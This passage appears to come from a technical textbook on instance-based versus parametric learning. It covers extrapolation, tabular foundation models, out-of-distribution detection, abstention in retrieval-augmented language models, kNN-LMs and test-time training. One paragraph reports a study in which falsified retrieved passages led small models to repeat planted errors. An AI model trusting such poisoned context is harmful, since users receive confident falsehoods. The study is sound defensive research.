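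A short calculation gives the cost in data. Let d be the number of features, and suppose that the function's slope has an upper limit. Averaging over a neighbourhood of radius r gives a bias of at most about r, so the squared bias is about r². The neighbourhood holds about n·rᵈ examples, and the error from noise is about 1/(n·rᵈ). Making r larger raises the bias and lowers the noise. The best compromise sets the two equal, which gives

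r ∝ n^(−1/(2+d)) and squared error ∝ n^(−2/(2+d)).

Halving the squared error therefore takes 2^((2+d)/2) times as much data, which is 4 times as much for d = 2 and 2,048 times for d = 20.

Eager methods face the same problem, because no method can guarantee a faster rate if only the limit on the function's slope is known. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent count for neural networks made of flat pieces, which need on the order of ε^(−d/2) pieces to approximate a curved function to within an error of ε. Halving the error therefore takes twice as many pieces for d = 2 and 1,024 times as many for d = 20.

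Stronger assumptions reduce the amount of data needed. If the function is linear, the squared error of a linear regression falls roughly as 1/n, so doubling the data halves it, however many features there are. Local methods can also do well with many features if only a few of them matter, or if the examples lie close to a surface with few dimensions. A good embedding helps by creating a space where one of these conditions holds.

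### How neural networks extrapolate

Many modern networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units computes a function made up of linear pieces. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that the predictions of a two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line along any direction away from the origin. The proof applies to an idealised, infinitely wide network, but they found the same behaviour in ordinary networks of various depths and widths. The predictions became nearly linear almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines explained more than 99% of their variation.

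These networks can therefore extrapolate linear functions but not most others, and Xu and colleagues saw them fail on quadratics, cosines and square roots. Their second theorem guarantees that the networks will extrapolate linear functions, given enough examples, if the training data cover every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when the examples left some directions out. They suggest this is one reason accidental correlations do harm. If every camel in a set of photographs is in a desert, some combinations of features are missing from the data. The pump records had the same kind of gap without case E.

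Rocha and colleagues trained small networks on y = x² between −3 and 3, which is close to the example above. Inside that range, extra data mostly improved the position of the linear pieces. Training a 12-unit network on 150 examples instead of 5 cut its error from 0.399 to 0.052, but raised the number of bends in use only from 10 to 12. Such a network resembles a set of local lines fitted during training, before the query arrives.

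Outside the range, the type of unit determined the network's predictions. A ReLU network extends its last straight segment, which has a slope of about 6 near x = 3, so it predicts roughly 6x − 9. At x = 10 that gives 51, close to the 58 from the lazy method's line through two neighbours. Sigmoid units, whose output is bounded above and below, made the network level off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. GELU units, which are common in language models, produced straight lines in both directions. At x = 200 the GELU network predicted about 1,100, while the correct value is 40,000.

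ReLU networks extrapolated almost perfectly when the target was |x|, because that function is two straight lines and the training data included the corner where they meet. They therefore failed on x² because the function doesn't match the form they can represent, and more training examples from the same range wouldn't fix this.

Larger networks with many input features often behave differently. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested image and text models on eight datasets. As inputs became less like the training data, predictions tended to move towards a constant, close to the best single answer a model could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the overall frequency of each class. For a model trained on squared error, it is the average output, which would be 6 in the squares example.

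They traced this to the size of the signals inside the network. Unfamiliar inputs matched the learned weights less well, so their signals shrank from layer to layer. The output then depended mostly on the constants added at each layer, which together came close to the best constant answer. They found exceptions, including adversarial inputs (those deliberately altered to fool a model), and do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

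A designer can use this tendency. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each option in a test where a correct classification earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 4, and abstaining earned nothing. With ten classes, the average reward for naming any one class is −3.5, so a network that falls back on averages will abstain. Their network abstained more often as the images became noisier. An ordinary classifier almost never abstained, because abstaining was never the right answer in its training data.

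Rocha and colleagues argue that the two findings are compatible. Runaway lines appear in networks with few inputs and no limit on the output. Networks tend towards a constant when they have many inputs, output a set of probabilities, or rescale their internal signals. Rocha and colleagues consider the constant more dangerous in one respect, because people are less likely to suspect a plausible middling value than an absurd one. However, the constant often has the smaller error. If y has levelled off at 16, a prediction of 6 at x = 10 is poor, but it is closer than the 51 that a ReLU network would give.

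### A direct comparison of memory and a parametric model

In *Eigen Memory Trees*, Rucker, Ash and colleagues (2022) compared lazy and eager learners on 206 datasets. Each learner received one example at a time, chose an answer, and got feedback only on whether that answer was right. The lazy learner stored every example in a branching index. To predict the reward for each possible answer, it retrieved one similar past example and used the reward recorded there. The eager learner was a linear model that used the features along with their squares and products.

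The memory program did significantly better than the linear model on 44 datasets and significantly worse on 151. A hybrid, which gave the memory program's prediction to the linear model as an extra feature, did better than either. It beat the linear model alone on 110 datasets and lost on 8. It beat the memory program on 167 and lost on 31, so memory alone was still the best choice for some problems. The memory program did relatively well when the features carried a lot of information about the answer and when a single direction explained much of the variation in the data, which made the index more useful.

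In a longer test on 116 datasets of 32,000 examples each, the hybrid still beat the linear model on 61 datasets when it could store only 1,000 examples.

The result supports combining the two approaches, but it is weak evidence against lazy methods in general, because this memory program used a single neighbour for each prediction and didn't adapt or average what it found. The comparison also provides little evidence about novel situations, because the examples in each stream came from one ordinary dataset. Rucker and colleagues did not determine how well their method works when conditions change.

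### Tabular models that read their examples at query time

A newer group of models combines the two approaches in another way. TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs, is a neural network for tables of data. A user gives it a table of labelled examples together with the rows to predict, and it answers without changing its weights. It can do this because its developers trained it beforehand on millions of synthetic tables. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, describe its output as an approximation of

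p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ.

Here D is the user's table and θ is a process that could have generated it. The formula averages the predictions of these processes, giving more weight to those that fit D well. The model reads D at query time, which is the lazy part. Training has already fixed the range of processes and the prior probability of each. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) cites work that likens such models to a soft form of k-NN with a learned measure of distance.

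These models now lead on ordinary tabular prediction. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports first place among 89 methods on TabArena, a standard benchmark. The model also came first overall on BeyondArena, which includes harder tests such as predicting for a hospital absent from the training data or for a later period. However, tuned conventional neural networks still did best on those grouped and temporal datasets. The reason may be dataset size more than novelty, since many of the temporal datasets are very large. On datasets of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched the best of the other methods.

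Reading the examples at query time doesn't seem to protect tabular foundation models when conditions change. In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine of them on three datasets. In one, the models saw voters from the rest of the United States and had to predict turnout in the South. In another, they had to predict high levels of lead in children's blood for households at a different level of poverty. The chance that a model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one generally fell, by between 0.003 and 0.060, and the type of change mattered more than the model. Models that did better on familiar data also tended to do better after the change, as earlier researchers had found for conventional methods. Loza and colleagues conclude that the new models have no inherent advantage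 in robustness, although they didn't test conventional models for comparison.

Their training probably explains this. In each synthetic task, the examples and the queries come from the same process, so the model learns to predict as if they match. Nguyen and colleagues also tested Drift-Resilient TabPFN, a version trained on synthetic processes that change over time. The change in the data still harmed the new version on every dataset where it had harmed the original, and the new version did measurably worse on three datasets.

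The same training can limit how far predictions go beyond the stored outputs. *From Tables to Time* (2025) used TabPFN-v2 to forecast time series and found that it continued trends poorly. The forecasts stayed within or close to the range of past values. The synthetic training tasks split each table at random into examples and queries, so the correct answers usually fell within the range of the examples.

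Changing how the data are presented can overcome this limit. Aguilar and colleagues gave TabPFN values of sin(x) over one full cycle and used it to predict the next. The error was 226.2%, but it fell to 0.1% with the same weights when they replaced x with two columns, sin x and cos x. These columns repeat every cycle, so each query now had close neighbours among the examples, which turned extrapolation into interpolation. The person who chose the columns had supplied the assumption that the pattern repeats. In the test with x², taking logarithms didn't bring the queries into range, and TabPFN still had an error of 85.4%.

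A pretrained model can also lead to predictions based on the wrong assumption. TimesFM, a forecasting model, continued the sine wave from the raw values with an error of 8.9%. It also predicted a sine wave when the data came from a polynomial that closely matches a sine wave over one cycle and then diverges sharply, and its error was 99.8%.

The clearest measurements come from *TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which turned mathematical word problems into tables. Each table follows one exact calculation, such as a price after a discount and tax. The models were given 102 rows as examples and had to predict the answers for 26 more, correct to the nearest whole number. In the harder version, the 26 rows were those with the largest answers, so nearly all the correct answers were larger than any in the examples. Most of these rows still had all their main inputs within the range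 of the examples.

The table gives average accuracy on 100 calculations based on school-level problems.

| Method | Random queries | Queries with the largest answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 nearest neighbours | 4.7% | 0.1% |
| TabPFN v2.5 | 39.5% | 7.8% |
| Linear regression | 17.2% | 14.7% |
| Quadratic regression | 42.0% | 38.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with the rows in its prompt | 49.6% | 39.2% |
| Symbolic regression (PySR) | 81.9% | 76.1% |

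Symbolic regression searches for a short formula built from operations such as addition and multiplication, the kind of formula that produced most of these answers. It answered all of the hardest queries correctly in 72 of the 100 tables, so the rows usually contained enough information. TabPFN v2.5 did so in 2 tables. Increasing the number of rows from 128 to 2,048, including the queries, raised TabPFN's accuracy by 22.5 percentage points on random queries but by only 0.4 points on queries with the largest answers.

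Exact accuracy is a strict measure for a statistical model, and TabPFN v2.5 did better on a less strict one. In a typical table, its predictions for the largest answers explained 76% of the variation. On the same measure, the older TabPFN v2 did worse than always predicting the average of the correct answers. Both versions read their examples at query time, so the improvement must come from other changes to the model or its training.

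GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, also read the rows at query time. On the tables where both it and TabPFN v2.5 had a score, it answered 39.2% of the hardest queries correctly, while TabPFN v2.5 answered 8.9%. Its training had included a great deal of arithmetic, which probably made the right kind of formula easier to find. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the prompt contained the column names and a problem identifier, either of which could have given the model a hint. On 13 tables based on problems from the AIME, a competition for strong school students, no method got more than about 18% of the hardest queries right. GPT-OSS-120B got 18.2%, and PySR fell to 15.7%.

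## Recognising that a query is unlike anything stored

The main safety argument for retrieval is that a system that keeps its cases can avoid bad extrapolations by measuring how far a query is from every stored case and refusing to answer when the distance is too large. Plain k-NN computes these distances but always answers, so the system also needs a threshold for refusing. The argument also depends on the distance being large whenever a query is new in a way that matters.

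### From a distance to a decision

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, set out the standard procedure for image classifiers:

1. Pass the stored examples through a trained network and keep their embeddings, each rescaled to length 1.
2. Embed and rescale the query in the same way, giving z*, and find its distance to the kth nearest stored embedding, r = ‖z* − z₍ₖ₎‖.
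3. Compute the same distance for a set of familiar examples, sort the results, and choose a threshold t that accepts most of them, typically 95%.
4. If r is at most t, answer. If it is larger, abstain or pass the query to a person.

The threshold is best set using familiar examples held out from the store, as *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) describes. A threshold based on stored examples could be too strict, because each stored example is its own nearest neighbour, at a distance of zero, and the network has probably fitted its training examples more tightly than it will fit new ones.

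Sun and colleagues report that the rescaling in the first two steps cut the share of novel images that were missed by 61%. Familiar images tend to produce longer embeddings than novel ones, so without rescaling, two familiar images can lie further apart than a familiar image and a novel one.

They also proved that the procedure makes the same decisions as an ideal (Bayes-optimal) classifier working from the estimated densities. The proof assumes that novel inputs are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense regions of familiar data. Real novel inputs often resemble familiar ones, and then the guarantee doesn't apply.

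The five pump records show how a distance threshold can go wrong. If we remove each record in turn and measure the distance to its nearest neighbour (k = 1), we get 0.29 for A, B, C and D, and 0.84 for E. A threshold of 0.3 accepts the first four, but it also accepts the sixth pump, at 0.19, because the distance leaves out shaft size. The same threshold would have rejected pump E when E first came in, even if E's record is correct.

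### Missed novelties and needless refusals

Suppose a larger workshop receives 1,000 pumps a year, 900 familiar and 100 of a new kind. Let the net cost of answering for a new pump be c times the cost of refusing a familiar one.

| Threshold | Familiar pumps refused | New pumps answered | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 180 | 30 | 180 + 30c |
| 0.3 | 45 | 60 | 45 + 60c |
| 0.5 | 9 | 80 | 9 + 80c |

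The strictest threshold gives the lowest loss when c is above 4.5, and the loosest does when c is below 1.8. If a needless refusal leads to a ten-minute inspection and a missed novelty can wreck a pump, the workshop should accept many needless refusals.

How rare the novelties are matters as much as the costs. Moving the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 refuses another 15% of familiar pumps and catches another 30% of new ones. If a share π of all pumps is new, the move pays off when

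c > (0.15/0.30) × (1 − π)/π.

With π at 10% this gives the 4.5 above, but with π at 1% it gives 49.5. At 1%, the 0.3 threshold would flag about 50 familiar pumps a year and only 4 new ones, and the staff might well start to ignore the flags.

A developer sets the threshold using familiar data and can therefore estimate in advance how often the system will refuse familiar queries. The number of novel queries it misses depends on which ones arrive later, so a developer who sets the threshold to accept 95% of familiar queries cannot infer from that figure what share of novel queries it will reject.

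### How well distance works on images

Sun and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it with images from five other datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the k-NN detector missed 29% of the novel ones, while a detector that used only the classifier's highest output probability missed 58%. On ImageNet, they missed 55% and 67%. Training the network instead with a method that pulls images of the same class together in the embedding lowered the k-NN detector's miss rate to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 38% on ImageNet.

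Those averages combine very different results for different kinds of novelty. *OpenOOD* (2022), a standard benchmark, separates "near" inputs, which belong to new classes but look like the familiar data, from "far" inputs, which also differ obviously in style or subject. *COMBOOD* (2026) reports that k-NN did best on both among methods that work on an already trained network, but that a combined method now beats it in most settings.

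In *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026), Shin and Kim report less favourable results for k-NN. They tested detectors on three networks trained on ImageNet, using *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), the larger version of the benchmark. The table gives the share of novel images missed, again with 95% of familiar images accepted, as a range across the three networks.

| Detector | What it uses | Near inputs missed | Far inputs missed |
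|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | Highest output probability | 66–82% | 49–52% |
| Energy | All the raw output scores | 69–93% | 38–85% |
| GEN | Spread of the output probabilities | 64–71% | 32–36% |
| k-NN | Distance to stored embeddings | 71–74% | 32–35% |
| MDS++ | Distance to a summary of each class's embeddings | 66–69% | 20–25% |

k-NN beats the weaker output-only detectors on far inputs, but GEN matches it there and does as well or better on near inputs. MDS++ does better than k-NN on both, although it needs only a statistical summary of the embeddings and not the individual examples. k-NN still wins in some settings: on far inputs for a 200-class version of ImageNet, it came ahead of the new method in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026).

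Every detector in the table misses most near inputs. Shin and Kim explain that a far input mostly fails to activate the features typical of its predicted class, while a near input activates them much as a familiar image does. Adding a signal designed for near inputs lowered k-NN's miss rate only to 67–71%. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) calls near inputs the hardest and most safety-relevant kind. Wrong answers are also most likely to look plausible for these inputs.

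An eager system, which generalises during training, can also recognise unfamiliar queries if it keeps some record of past inputs. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, an ordinary trained classifier makes the predictions, and only the detector consults the stored embeddings. A developer can add the same detector to an existing classifier by keeping its training embeddings, or a small sample of them. On ImageNet, the detector missed 54.3% of novelties with a random 1% of the embeddings, compared with 54.7% with the full set, and the smaller set added no measurable time per image.

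### Novel features that the embedding leaves out

The pump distance missed the shaft because an engineer had chosen features that didn't capture it. A trained embedding can have the same gap without anyone choosing its features. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, and the network's embeddings of the two overlapped heavily. A distance-based detector ranked a dog as stranger than an image from the trained classes only 53.7% of the time, where 50% is chance.

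No detector that uses the same embedding can remove all of this error. Li and colleagues trained classifiers directly on labelled familiar and novel embeddings, which a real detector never has, and even these classifiers could not fully separate the harder sets. Where the embedding did keep useful features, irrelevant ones obscured them. Keeping only the most informative directions improved the distance-based ranking by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one kind of novelty did worse on others.

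The problem can be worst when all the training data come from one narrow field. In a set of X-rays, knowing that an image is an X-ray doesn't help to tell one disease from another, so training doesn't push a network to represent that fact. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) proved that if the features that mark the field are independent of those that mark the class, the most compressed embedding that still predicts the class contains no information about the field. Real networks compress less than this idealised case, but they still show the effect. Detectors on networks trained on medical images failed to flag 53% of handwritten digits as unfamiliar.

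A general-purpose embedding has the opposite weakness. With embeddings from DINOv2, a network pretrained on varied images, k-NN missed only 0.9% of inputs from outside the field but 79.7% of new classes within it. Yang and colleagues therefore use two detectors in sequence, one using the general embedding to reject inputs from other fields and the other using the specialised embedding to look for new classes.

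In materials science the detectors barely worked. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 of them on networks that predict properties of crystals, with whole groups such as oxides or cubic crystals held out as novel. The best detector ranked a novel material as stranger than a familiar one 53.1% of the time, and k-NN managed about 51%. On three of the five tasks, even a classifier trained with the correct labels did no better than chance. The novel materials could differ substantially from the familiar ones in chemical composition, but the embedding did not preserve the difference. Yu and colleagues suggest that a network can predict stiffness, for example, from coarse quantities such as density, so training does little to make it preserve other information.

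Failing to recognise a novel query is sometimes harmless. In 111 of the 264 combinations of task, network and held-out group, the networks' errors were no larger on the novel materials than on familiar ones. Where errors were larger on the novel materials, distance-based detectors generally did better as the gap widened. They were still far from reliable, since abstaining on the materials they flagged achieved at most 37% of the possible improvement over abstaining at random.

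Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines*, describe instance-based models as robust to changes in the data if an adequate representation is available. This condition is hard to meet because whoever builds the representation has to preserve differences that have not mattered yet.

### Familiar queries with new answers

Even a perfect embedding can't show that the right answer to a familiar query has changed. In the lubricant example, the switch doesn't change a pump's distance to the stored cases, but it may make the stored repairs wrong.

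P(x) is the distribution of queries, and P(y | x) is the distribution of correct answers to a given query. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) distinguishes "virtual drift", where only P(x) changes, from "real drift", where only P(y | x) changes. A distance detector computes a score T(x) from the query alone, so if P(x) stays the same, the distribution of T(x) does too, even if the correct answers change. The same is true of any monitor that uses only inputs, including one that tracks a neural network's outputs, because those depend only on x while the weights are fixed. In tests on two kinds of risk decision, *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) found that none of its monitoring measures moved when only P(y | x) changed.

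The only way to notice that stored repairs have become less reliable is to check some outcomes. Suppose the repairs always used to work, but after a change one in ten fails. A random check of n repairs will include at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 95% at n = 29. A case-based system that tests its solutions and records the results already collects this evidence, but the owners of an eager system can collect it just as well.

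### Rare cases that the system refuses

A threshold set to accept 95% of familiar queries rejects the other 5%, and these rejections aren't spread evenly across the familiar data. Li and colleagues point out that an unusual input may come from a sparse region of that data rather than from a changed source, and a distance detector can't distinguish the two cases.

The choice of k can make this worse. Suppose a hospital's program has records of 30 patients with a rare disease and uses k = 50. The 50 nearest neighbours of the next such patient must include people without the disease, and the 50th is probably far away. The program may therefore reject the patient's case as unfamiliar, although it holds 30 good precedents. A smaller k would fix that, but with k = 1 a single false record is enough to make a query look familiar. A developer could instead set a separate threshold for each disease,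 but would need to know in advance which groups will matter.

### Language models whose retrieved text falls short

A version of the same decision arises in language models with retrieval. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026) point out in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* that a search by embedding always returns its k closest passages, even when the answer is nowhere in the store. A distance threshold would catch some of these failures, but a passage can be very close to the question and still lack the answer. For example, a system asked when the director of the film *Parasite* was born might retrieve one passage that names the director and another about the film's awards, which are both relevant but don't give a date of birth.

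Chen and colleagues told twelve models, ranging from 135 million to 32 billion parameters, to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence, and refused up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence. Phi-4, which answered the fewest questions with insufficient evidence, refused 18.3% of those with sufficient evidence.

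*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested 27 somewhat stronger models, though not the largest commercial ones, on 1,000 questions about the video game Minecraft. The store held a March 2025 copy of the game's wiki, and 300 of the questions concerned features added later. To answer these correctly, a model had to say that the information was missing. The table shows how often the models did so. The last column gives the results when a model could request up to two more rounds of retrieval.

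| Model | No retrieval | One retrieval | Repeated retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 36.0% | 19.7% |
| Average of all 40 model settings | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |

This supports the safety argument, because retrieval gave the models something to compare the question with. Asked about copper horse armour, Gemma 4 31B answered that the retrieved text listed only leather, iron, gold and diamond versions, and that it could not tell whether a copper one existed. But some models treated the omission as proof that the item did not exist. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armour was not a recognised item and so gave no protection, when it actually gives 4 points.

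With more retrieval, the models became less cautious, but their accuracy on answerable questions barely rose, from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one example, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. The k-NN program made the same mistake when it offered a pancake recipe for bread. The extra passages may not have been the cause, because the prompt for repeated retrieval also differed. Larger models were more accurate, but neither size nor release date was significantly associated with declining to answer.

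Retrieval can also make models less cautious. According to Chen and colleagues, *Sufficient Context* (2024) reported that wrong answers rose from 10.2% with no retrieved text to 66.1% with insufficient text. The effect probably depends on how a model behaves without retrieval. A model that guesses freely can become more careful, while one that already holds back can gain false confidence from a relevant passage.

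Training a model to abstain mostly moves it along the same trade-off as changing a threshold. In the Minecraft test, Trust-Align 3B, a model trained this way, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the model it came from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. A strict prompt can have a similar effect. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that was told to answer only from the supplied text and was given three true but off-topic passages with each question. The model abstained in all 147 runs, although it had answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages and a different prompt.

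Another approach is to check the evidence before the model answers. Chen and colleagues built a small program that scores whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any of them offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates them sufficient together. The program ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model given the same evidence, and took 36.5 milliseconds per question.

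A check for sufficiency can't detect a passage that is complete but false, as would happen with pump E if the technician ticked the wrong box. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, edited passages to support a wrong answer and gave them to three small models with instructions to abstain if the text was insufficient. The models answered at most 3% of questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% when a passage was false, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Comparing each answer with the model's answer without any passages cut the rate to 13.3%, but discarded many correct answers. Checking whether the passages contradicted the model's own answer kept more of the correct ones, but failed when the model's memory contained the same mistake as the passage.

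## Retrieval inside language models

A language model finishes its main training before anyone asks it a question, but developers can still add stored cases afterwards. They can mix the cases into the model's output, put them in its prompt, or briefly train the model on them before it answers. How well each method works depends heavily on what the model learned during its main training.

### Mixing cases into the output

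A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, combined this distribution with a second one taken from stored examples, and called the result a kNN-LM.

To build the store, a developer runs the trained model once over a body of text. For each word in the text, the program saves the model's embedding of the preceding words, along with the word that came next. At query time, it embeds the current context x and finds the k closest stored contexts. Each neighbour supports its own next word, with a weight that shrinks as its distance dᵢ grows:

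p(kNN)(y | x) ∝ Σ exp(−dᵢ), summed over the neighbours whose next word was y.

The final prediction is a weighted average of the two distributions:

p = λ p(kNN) + (1 − λ) p(LM).

Suppose a model in the pump workshop has to continue the sentence "The pump was hot and shaking, and the fault was in the". The program retrieves three neighbours. Two, at distances 1.0 and 1.5, continue with "shaft", and the third, at distance 2.0, continues with "bearing". Their weights are 0.368, 0.223 and 0.135, so the neighbours give "shaft" a probability of (0.368 + 0.223)/0.726, or 0.81.

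| Next word | Model alone | Neighbours alone | Mixed, λ = 0.25 | Mixed, λ = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bearing | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| shaft | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| all others | 0.30 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

At λ = 0.25 the mixture gives "bearing" a higher probability than "shaft", and the order reverses when λ is above about 0.32. The developer chooses λ in advance by trying values on held-out text. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.25 worked best when the model, the store and the test text all came from Wikipedia. When a model trained on Wikipedia predicted the text of books using a store of other books, the best value was 0.65.

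Retrieval lowered a language model's perplexity on a standard Wikipedia test from 18.65 to 16.12. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. The store held only text that the model had already trained on, so the model's weights had not kept everything useful in that text. The biggest improvements were on rare patterns such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences.

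The store could replace some training. A model trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on 3 billion had 15.17. When the model trained on less data could look up neighbours among the 3 billion words, its perplexity was 13.73. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that learning which contexts are alike is easier than learning what follows them. A model can place "Dickens wrote" close to "Dickens is the author of" without being able to name any of his books. That similarity comes from eager training, though. When they replaced the learned embeddings with simple counts of short word sequences, perplexity improved by only about 0.2 points.

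### Where kNN-LMs fell short

Better prediction of text did not lead to better reasoning in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024), which added kNN stores to three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One store held 610 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, news and reviews, and the other held 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each store lowered perplexity on text of its own kind and raised it on the other kind.

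They report gains on eight of nine tasks that a model can mostly solve by matching patterns, such as judging whether a review is positive. Many of these gains were about a point or less, and not all came from relevant cases. The textbook store raised Llama 2's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 79.7% to 82.6%. In one example they examined, the retrieved sentences happened to sound positive but had nothing to do with the review.

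On most reasoning tasks, the stores either made no difference or reduced performance. Adding the encyclopedia store lowered Llama 2's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 14.8% to 12.1%. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two sets of questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, the same store changed accuracy by less than one percentage point for all three models.

Some failures show how retrieved text can lead to a wrong answer. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model alone correctly answered Tesco, but with the store it answered Asda, because "Asda" had followed the words "supermarket giant" in a retrieved sentence. Another question asked for an actor who had appeared in both *Stargate SG-1* and *Twin Peaks*. The neighbours supplied only actors from *Stargate SG-1*, and the program chose one of them. A third question listed eleven musical instruments and asked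 how many there were. The model alone counted them correctly, but the store supplied numbers from unrelated sentences and the answer became 10.

To test whether poor retrieval was to blame, Geng and colleagues built stores that always had the correct answer among the neighbours. This raised Llama 3's accuracy from 23.6% to 46.4% on Natural Questions and from 25.1% to 49.9% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from different passages. Better retrieval would have helped, but the program still got more than half of the questions wrong even when the correct answer had been retrieved.

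The formula explains part of this. The neighbours can only raise the probability of words that followed similar contexts, and each contributes separately, so p(kNN) cannot compare two cast lists or count instruments. Any reasoning has to come from p(LM), which never receives the retrieved text. These models are weak by current standards, so their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the formula would limit the neighbours in the same way with a stronger model.

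### Putting retrieved text in the prompt

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives the model stored cases to read at query time. Before any query, a developer divides a collection of documents into passages and stores an embedding of each. When a question arrives, the program puts the passages with the closest embeddings before the question in the prompt.

Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the method under this name in 2020, using articles from Wikipedia. Their version also averaged over the retrieved documents:

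p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(y | x, z),

where x is the question, y the answer and z a retrieved document. The first factor is the weight that the retrieval step gives to a document, and the second is the model's prediction after reading it. As in a kNN-LM, the result is a weighted average, but here every distribution in the average comes from a model that has processed the retrieved text. As Lampinen and colleagues point out, each document is in effect just added to the front of the prompt.

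Later systems often put several passages in the same prompt so the model can combine them. Given the cast lists of both series, it can look for the name that appears in each. Some developers have also trained the retrieval step, or trained the language model with retrieved passages in its context from the start. Geng and colleagues suggested that training the retrieval step would probably improve their own setup, which only compared the model's internal embeddings. Other systems search more than once, so that a name found in the first passage can guide the next search. In the Minecraft tests, however, repeated searching mostly made models less cautious.

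In a standard transformer, the network design behind most language models, each token is compared with the others in the prompt, so doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation needed for these comparisons. The model must also be able to use the text it is given, which older models often could not do.

### Training on the neighbours

Test-time training puts the cases into the weights for the length of one query. Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*, indexed 210 million sequences from the Pile, a large public collection of text. For each test input, their program retrieved up to 50 neighbours, z₁ to z₅₀, and took one training step on each. In its simplest form, with weights θ, learning rate η and prediction loss L, the step is

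θᵢ = θᵢ₋₁ − η ∇L(θᵢ₋₁; zᵢ).

The program made its prediction with the final weights and then reset them to θ₀ before the next query. Discarding the adapted weights fits Aha's description of a purely lazy problem solver, except that θ₀ itself comes from eager training. Starting with the nearest neighbour worked much better than finishing with it, perhaps because the first step is then large and in a good direction.

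The table gives results in bits per byte for GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters. Bits per byte is the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better.

| Method | All of the Pile | Computer code | Enron emails | BookCorpus2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1.07 | 1.95 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| Neighbours in the prompt | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.28 | 0.95 |
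| Neighbours mixed into the output | 0.99 | 1.06 | 1.16 | 0.96 |
| Training on the neighbours | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Training on the neighbours worked best overall, and by far the best on code, but it made predictions slightly worse for one collection of books. The comparison put the other two methods at a disadvantage. GPT-2 has a short context window and had not been trained to use retrieved text. The mixing method was a variant of the kNN-LM that saved computation by searching once per document instead of once per word.

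Some of the gain also came from new information. GPT-2's training data contained little code, and improvements were smaller for kinds of text that were already well represented in a model's training data. About 4% of the test inputs had a near-exact match in the index, so for these the program was close to looking up the answer. The program also chose neighbours using the same text it then had to predict, which could have inflated the results. When Hardt and Sun used the first half of each text for retrieval and predicted only the second half, the results barely changed.

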